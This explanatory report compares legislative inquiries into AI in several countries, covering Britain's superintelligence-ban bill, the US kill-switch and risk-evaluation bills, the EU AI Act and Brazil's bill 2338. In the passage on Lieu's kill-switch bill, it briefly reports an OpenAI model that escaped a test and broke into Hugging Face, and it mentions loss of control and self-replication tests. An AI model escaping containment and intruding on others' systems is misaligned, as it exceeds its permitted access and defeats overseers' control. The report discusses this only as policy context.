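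Sobel's own proposal went much further. On 8 September, six days before his committee reported, he introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

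Sobel proposed the ban himself, not on behalf of his committee. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help, and the government said a ban was not the right approach. Its reply to the committee was due in mid-November, but there was no sign of one by early December.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, co-founded a technology company before he became a Labour MP and was a Treasury minister under Gordon Brown. His committee examined the most capable AI models, hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic staff in October, and published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Citing OECD estimates, the committee said AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it thought people and businesses would adopt AI widely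 only if they trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged their trust.

The MPs found ten gaps in British law and policy, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Knowing what the risks are.** The government has not defined which harms are acceptable. The AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine models, and companies have no general duty to report incidents to it.
- **Checking before release.** Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims, and the company need not produce evidence of safety before it releases a model. There are also too few controls on training and on how companies use a model internally before they release it.
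- **Stopping a dangerous model.** Ministers lack the power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it.
- **Dealing with the consequences.** Victims have inadequate routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee suggested five approaches that would work together: specific new rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked for evidence on a global convention the same day. A convention would be useful because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and British law could keep a model off the British market but could hardly stop a laboratory in California from training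 it.

### The British government's answer

Before the report came out, ministers avoided committing themselves. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Liam Byrne in a letter of 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, officials admitted at the October hearing that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

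Burnham moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November, when he appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of select committees question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Liam Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of Byrne's exchange with him. Byrne asked about companies using AI to improve AI without people in the loop, which he said "obviously creates a new risk of loss of control". This time he was giving his own view, not a whistleblower's.

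Burnham replied with four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Liam Byrne said these "echo a lot of the principles" in his report, and the aims are indeed similar.

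The two men differ, or at least have not yet agreed, over how to achieve these aims. Liam Byrne's committee wanted legal powers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help. The only bill he promised to pass was on cyber security and would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. A formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027.

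Liam Byrne also asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the AI laboratories were themselves worried and had told him intervention was needed. That may well be true, but Stowell's committee had warned about this situation, in which large companies help to shape the rules for their own industry. Burnham also had separate advice from the institute, so the companies did not necessarily write his policy.

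### Australia: Tony Sheldon and Jo Briskey

Tony Sheldon led Australia's Transport Workers' Union before he became a Labor senator, and his committee's November 2024 report emphasized workplace issues. Its thirteen recommendations included extending workplace safety law to cover AI and consulting workers before employers introduce it. The committee also wanted a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and wanted general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to be explicitly classed as high-risk. Sheldon was most critical of technology companies that had trained models on Australian creative work without paying for it, and compared them to pirates.

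The opposition's senators dissented. They objected to treating every use of AI that affects people at work as high-risk, but took some security risks more seriously than the majority did. They thought AI was a greater threat to cyber security and democratic institutions than to the creative industries. The Greens complained that the report lacked an overall strategy to bring Australian rules into line with those elsewhere.

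When the government tabled its response in April 2026, it had already decided the most important question, whether to adopt the new law Sheldon's committee had proposed. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators instead. The plan did provide for an AI Safety Institute, which would study and test AI systems but not regulate them.

Parliament returned to the question within months. Jo Briskey, another former union official, had been in parliament for little more than a year when she became chair of the joint committee in August 2026. She had about three months to complete the inquiry, while Liam Byrne's committee expects to study the subject for years. The final report made more than 40 recommendations and backed a safety regulator, which would go well beyond the 2025 plan.

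Senator David Pocock complained that the prime minister's office had vetted the committee's October letter. Briskey insisted that the committee was independent, and its support for a regulator in November gives her claim some weight. But an adviser could still have influenced the October letter. Showing a draft to the government is also a poor way to reassure the public, even if the adviser changed nothing important.

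### Ireland and Germany

Ireland has to apply the European Union's AI Act, so its parliamentarians have less freedom to design their own system. Malcolm Byrne, a Fianna Fáil member who used to work in communications for the Higher Education Authority, chairs the Irish parliament's joint committee on AI. Its first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations, many of them about public services and the effects of AI on children, older people and disabled people. The committee also wanted the government to give the planned AI Office enough money and staff.

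That last request matters beyond Ireland, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. In February 2026 the government published an outline of a bill to create the office. Ministers had promised the office before Malcolm Byrne's committee reported, so the committee deserves little credit for the office's existence. The committee's advice is more likely to affect how well the office works.

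Germany's Enquete commission worked more slowly. Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat with a physics degree, chaired it from 2018 to 2020. She had already led an Enquete commission on growth and quality of life, so she knew how hard it was to get politicians and outside experts to write a report together. The AI commission had 19 of each. They wrote about 800 pages on subjects including health, work, transport and the media, and argued that AI should serve people and that Europe should build systems the public could trust. They spent far more effort on the uses of AI in these areas than on the possibility of losing control of it.

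Members agreed only in part and attached dissenting statements (*Sondervoten*) to the final report. The opposition parties used these to explain where they would have gone further or chosen a different policy. The statements make the report longer and less convenient for a minister who wants one clear answer, but readers can see which recommendations had broad support. That is harder to tell from a British report whose members settled their differences in private.

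The German government updated its AI strategy in December 2020, a few weeks after the Bundestag debated the report, and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. Kolbe's commission had also wanted more support for AI, but the governing parties agreed on the extra money in June, as part of a pandemic stimulus package, before the commission finished its work.

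## Inquiries meant to produce AI laws: the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil

Legislators who lead an inquiry can introduce a bill themselves instead of waiting for a minister to act, but they still need a majority to pass it. By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Dragoș Tudorache had much more success in the European Parliament, partly because the European Commission had proposed a law before his inquiry finished.

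### Chuck Schumer's closed forums

As Senate majority leader in 2023, the New York Democrat Chuck Schumer largely decided which bills senators voted on. He wanted his colleagues to learn about AI before they wrote bills about it, so he and three other senators held nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. The first brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the Capitol, along with union leaders and civil rights campaigners. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, without specifying what role, and everyone raised a hand.

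A later forum covered "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who fears that people will lose control of advanced systems, and Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher who thinks such fears are overblown.

The public could not watch the forums. Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not question the executives aloud at the first one, and Josh Hawley compared it to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that in June 2023 their group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the off-the-record meetings, and they still call the secrecy "a consequential mistake".

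Schumer's group published its roadmap in May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The clearest proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI, a target from the National Security Commission on AI. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that the senators wanted to use emergency appropriations and that some of the money would have gone to broader science programmes. On regulation, the senators mostly asked Senate committees to consider questions, such as when a developer should have to test a model before releasing it.

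Fortune (2024) wrote that the senators had "punted" on regulation. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Altman and industry lobbyists had written it. Greer's comment was harsh on the researchers and campaigners who had taken part, but the senators did specify an amount of spending and leave the rules for later.

Schumer told the New York Times that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and that he had not wanted to rush. He also said the committees could pass bills one at a time, without waiting for a comprehensive law. The plan was reasonable if Democrats kept the Senate, but they lost their majority that November.

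### Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's licensing plan

In 2023 Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate's judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley, of Missouri, was its senior Republican. Both had been state attorneys general and were more used to suing companies than consulting them. They held their hearings in public.

At the first hearing, in May, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety rules. He also wanted outside audits and specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested a safety review before release, like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

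Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed losing control of AI.

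The two senators published a framework that September. Under it, an independent oversight body would license advanced general-purpose models and systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would be liable for harm and have to disclose information about their models. The licensing idea was close to Altman's. Marcus, who had no AI company to protect in 2023, wanted something at least as strict, which is a reason to doubt that the idea reflected regulatory capture.

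Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 was narrower. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them for testing to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, says the tests would cover weaponisation and loss of control. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not put a model on the market until the model met the bill's safety criteria. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day.

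*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presented the bill as protection for national security, civil liberties and workers. The bill also appealed to people worried about extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. The bill's main weakness is that it prohibits only deployment, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

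The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter lists no action since. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on AI legislation. The 2025 bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Blumenthal will then be back in the majority, so the pair may have a better chance if they try again.

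### Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu

Two Californians with more technical training than most politicians led the House task force. Obernolte, a Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Lieu, a Democrat, studied computer science before he became a military lawyer. The Speaker and the Democratic leader each appointed twelve members, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Hakeem Jeffries's office.

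Their December 2024 report had 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), though ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) counts 85. The members preferred "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework" (quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*), in which agencies that already oversee medicine or finance would also oversee AI in those fields. None of the fifteen chapters was about catastrophic risk, and the members saw little evidence for restricting models with published weights.

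Both men have since proposed rules for the models themselves. In interviews in 2023, Obernolte made light of the idea of an evil robot army and worried more about privacy and fraud. On 23 July 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to commission independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. He said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" while giving companies clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

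Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act the same day, with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. He argued for the bill in August in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), using as his main example the OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

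The bill might not have covered that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that requirement could exempt a new model during the months when people know least about it. Lawmakers could fix both problems, but Lieu wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends, which leaves little time.

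The two men disagree more about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Obernolte supported a ten-year halt to state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on state laws aimed at the development of AI models. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reporting.

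Lieu accepts preemption if the federal standard is good enough, but wants states to remain free to go further. On 9 November he asked companies whether they wanted one federal government or fifty states to regulate them. Ten days later, Trahan moved towards Lieu's position with a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve stricter state laws. She had not published the revised text when Broadband Breakfast reported on the changes, and her summary does not show that Obernolte has changed his mind.

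Lieu is in a stronger position to get his way. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He was already co-chairing the party's own AI commission, according to Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026). Obernolte won re-election (Associated Press, *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*) but will be in the minority from January. Some senior Democrats had held back their own frontier AI bill until then. In July, an aide asked Guggenheim why they should negotiate with themselves before knowing who would control Congress.

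### A new committee in Congress?

Several Democrats want a permanent or at least better-equipped forum for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado repeated the idea on 19 November in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to be the next majority leader. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without people in control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

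Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and liability for developers, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favours a joint committee, mainly because the think tank considers automated AI research too urgent for Congress's usual process.

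A joint committee could help the House and Senate agree on one bill. But many special committees in Congress can only investigate, and the existing committees seldom like to give up their power over legislation. Hickenlooper wants the new committee to "complement" them, and Van Hollen wants to strengthen them. If neither senator would let the new committee approve a bill, Congress might just get a version of Schumer's forums that voters could watch, though that would still be an improvement.

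### The European Union: Dragoș Tudorache

Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, had been a judge and an interior minister. From 2020 to 2022 he chaired the European Parliament's special committee on AI, which could recommend laws but not write them. Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted its report. Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, then became co-rapporteurs for the AI Act and negotiated it with national governments.

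The special committee wanted rules that depended on the risk of each use of AI and placed lighter burdens on small companies. Both ideas are in the Act, but the Commission had already proposed them in April 2021, a year before the committee finished. The committee also warned about mass surveillance. Parliament later voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, but governments insisted on exceptions for the police.

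The Act's rules for general-purpose models owe much less to the committee. ChatGPT appeared six months after Parliament approved the committee's report, and Tudorache and Benifei then added duties for the developers of such models, whatever people use them for. The final law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Tudorache had moved beyond his committee's principle of regulating uses, and fortunately he could still change the text.

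Tudorache was more cautious about predictions of disaster. In April 2023 he and other members of the European Parliament responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They shared some of its concerns but thought parts of it were alarmist, and asked for an international summit. The AI Act became law in 2024, the year he left Parliament.

### Canada: Joël Lightbound

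Lightbound, a Liberal lawyer from Quebec, chaired the House of Commons industry committee while it examined the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government had introduced the act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left ministers to define the term later. Critics objected to this, and to having the law enforced by an official in the industry department, which is also responsible for promoting the AI business.

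The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised substantial amendments as the committee's hearings began in September 2023, so witnesses had to comment on the bill without seeing its final wording. Bengio still urged the members to pass it quickly. The committee started with the privacy half of the bill and got stuck on a proposed new tribunal. In late 2024, an unrelated dispute over government documents halted the work of the whole House. The bill lapsed when Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended in January 2025.

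Lightbound could do little about most of this because his party lacked a majority and the government had tied the two laws together. He joined the cabinet that May, responsible for public works and procurement. He is not known for a position on catastrophic risk.

*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 1 December 2026) reported cross-party interest in a standing committee on AI. Such a committee would keep its expertise from one bill to the next. It would not have saved the 2022 act, though, because members had plenty of evidence but lacked a finished bill that they could consider separately.

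### Brazil: Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, led a commission of eighteen jurists that worked for most of 2022. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of data protection law, was the rapporteur. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had appointed the commission because an AI bill from the lower house contained little beyond general principles. In December 2022, the commission delivered a report of more than 900 pages that included a draft law, which Pacheco introduced in May 2023 as bill 2338.

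Like the Europeans, the jurists wanted stricter rules for riskier systems and a ban on the worst uses, but they put more emphasis on individual rights. People affected by an AI decision would be able to ask for an explanation, contest the decision and, in many cases, have a person review it. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have to pay for the harm the systems caused even if nobody could prove negligence.

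Senators kept the tiers of risk but changed much else before they passed the bill on 10 December 2024:

- **Liability.** They dropped the jurists' special rule and relied on existing civil and consumer law.
- **Rights.** They limited the strongest rights, including human review, mainly to high-risk systems.
- **Social media.** A late amendment removed the platforms' recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk uses.
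- **Copyright.** They added a duty to pay rights holders when developers train commercial AI on their work.
- **General-purpose models.** They added duties for such models, including those that pose systemic risk.
- **Enforcement.** The jurists had left the government to choose a regulator. The senators put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating the existing ones.

The Senate's bill helps people seeking compensation less than the jurists' draft did, but it is stronger for authors and musicians and more useful against the dangers of very capable models, which the jurists had hardly considered before ChatGPT. Cueva's work on AI has mostly concerned courts, privacy and consumers, and he has made no prominent statement on extinction risk.

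The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which gave it to a special committee in 2025 with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee had not voted on it by the end of that year. If the deputies amend the bill, the Senate must accept or reject the changes before the bill goes to the president.
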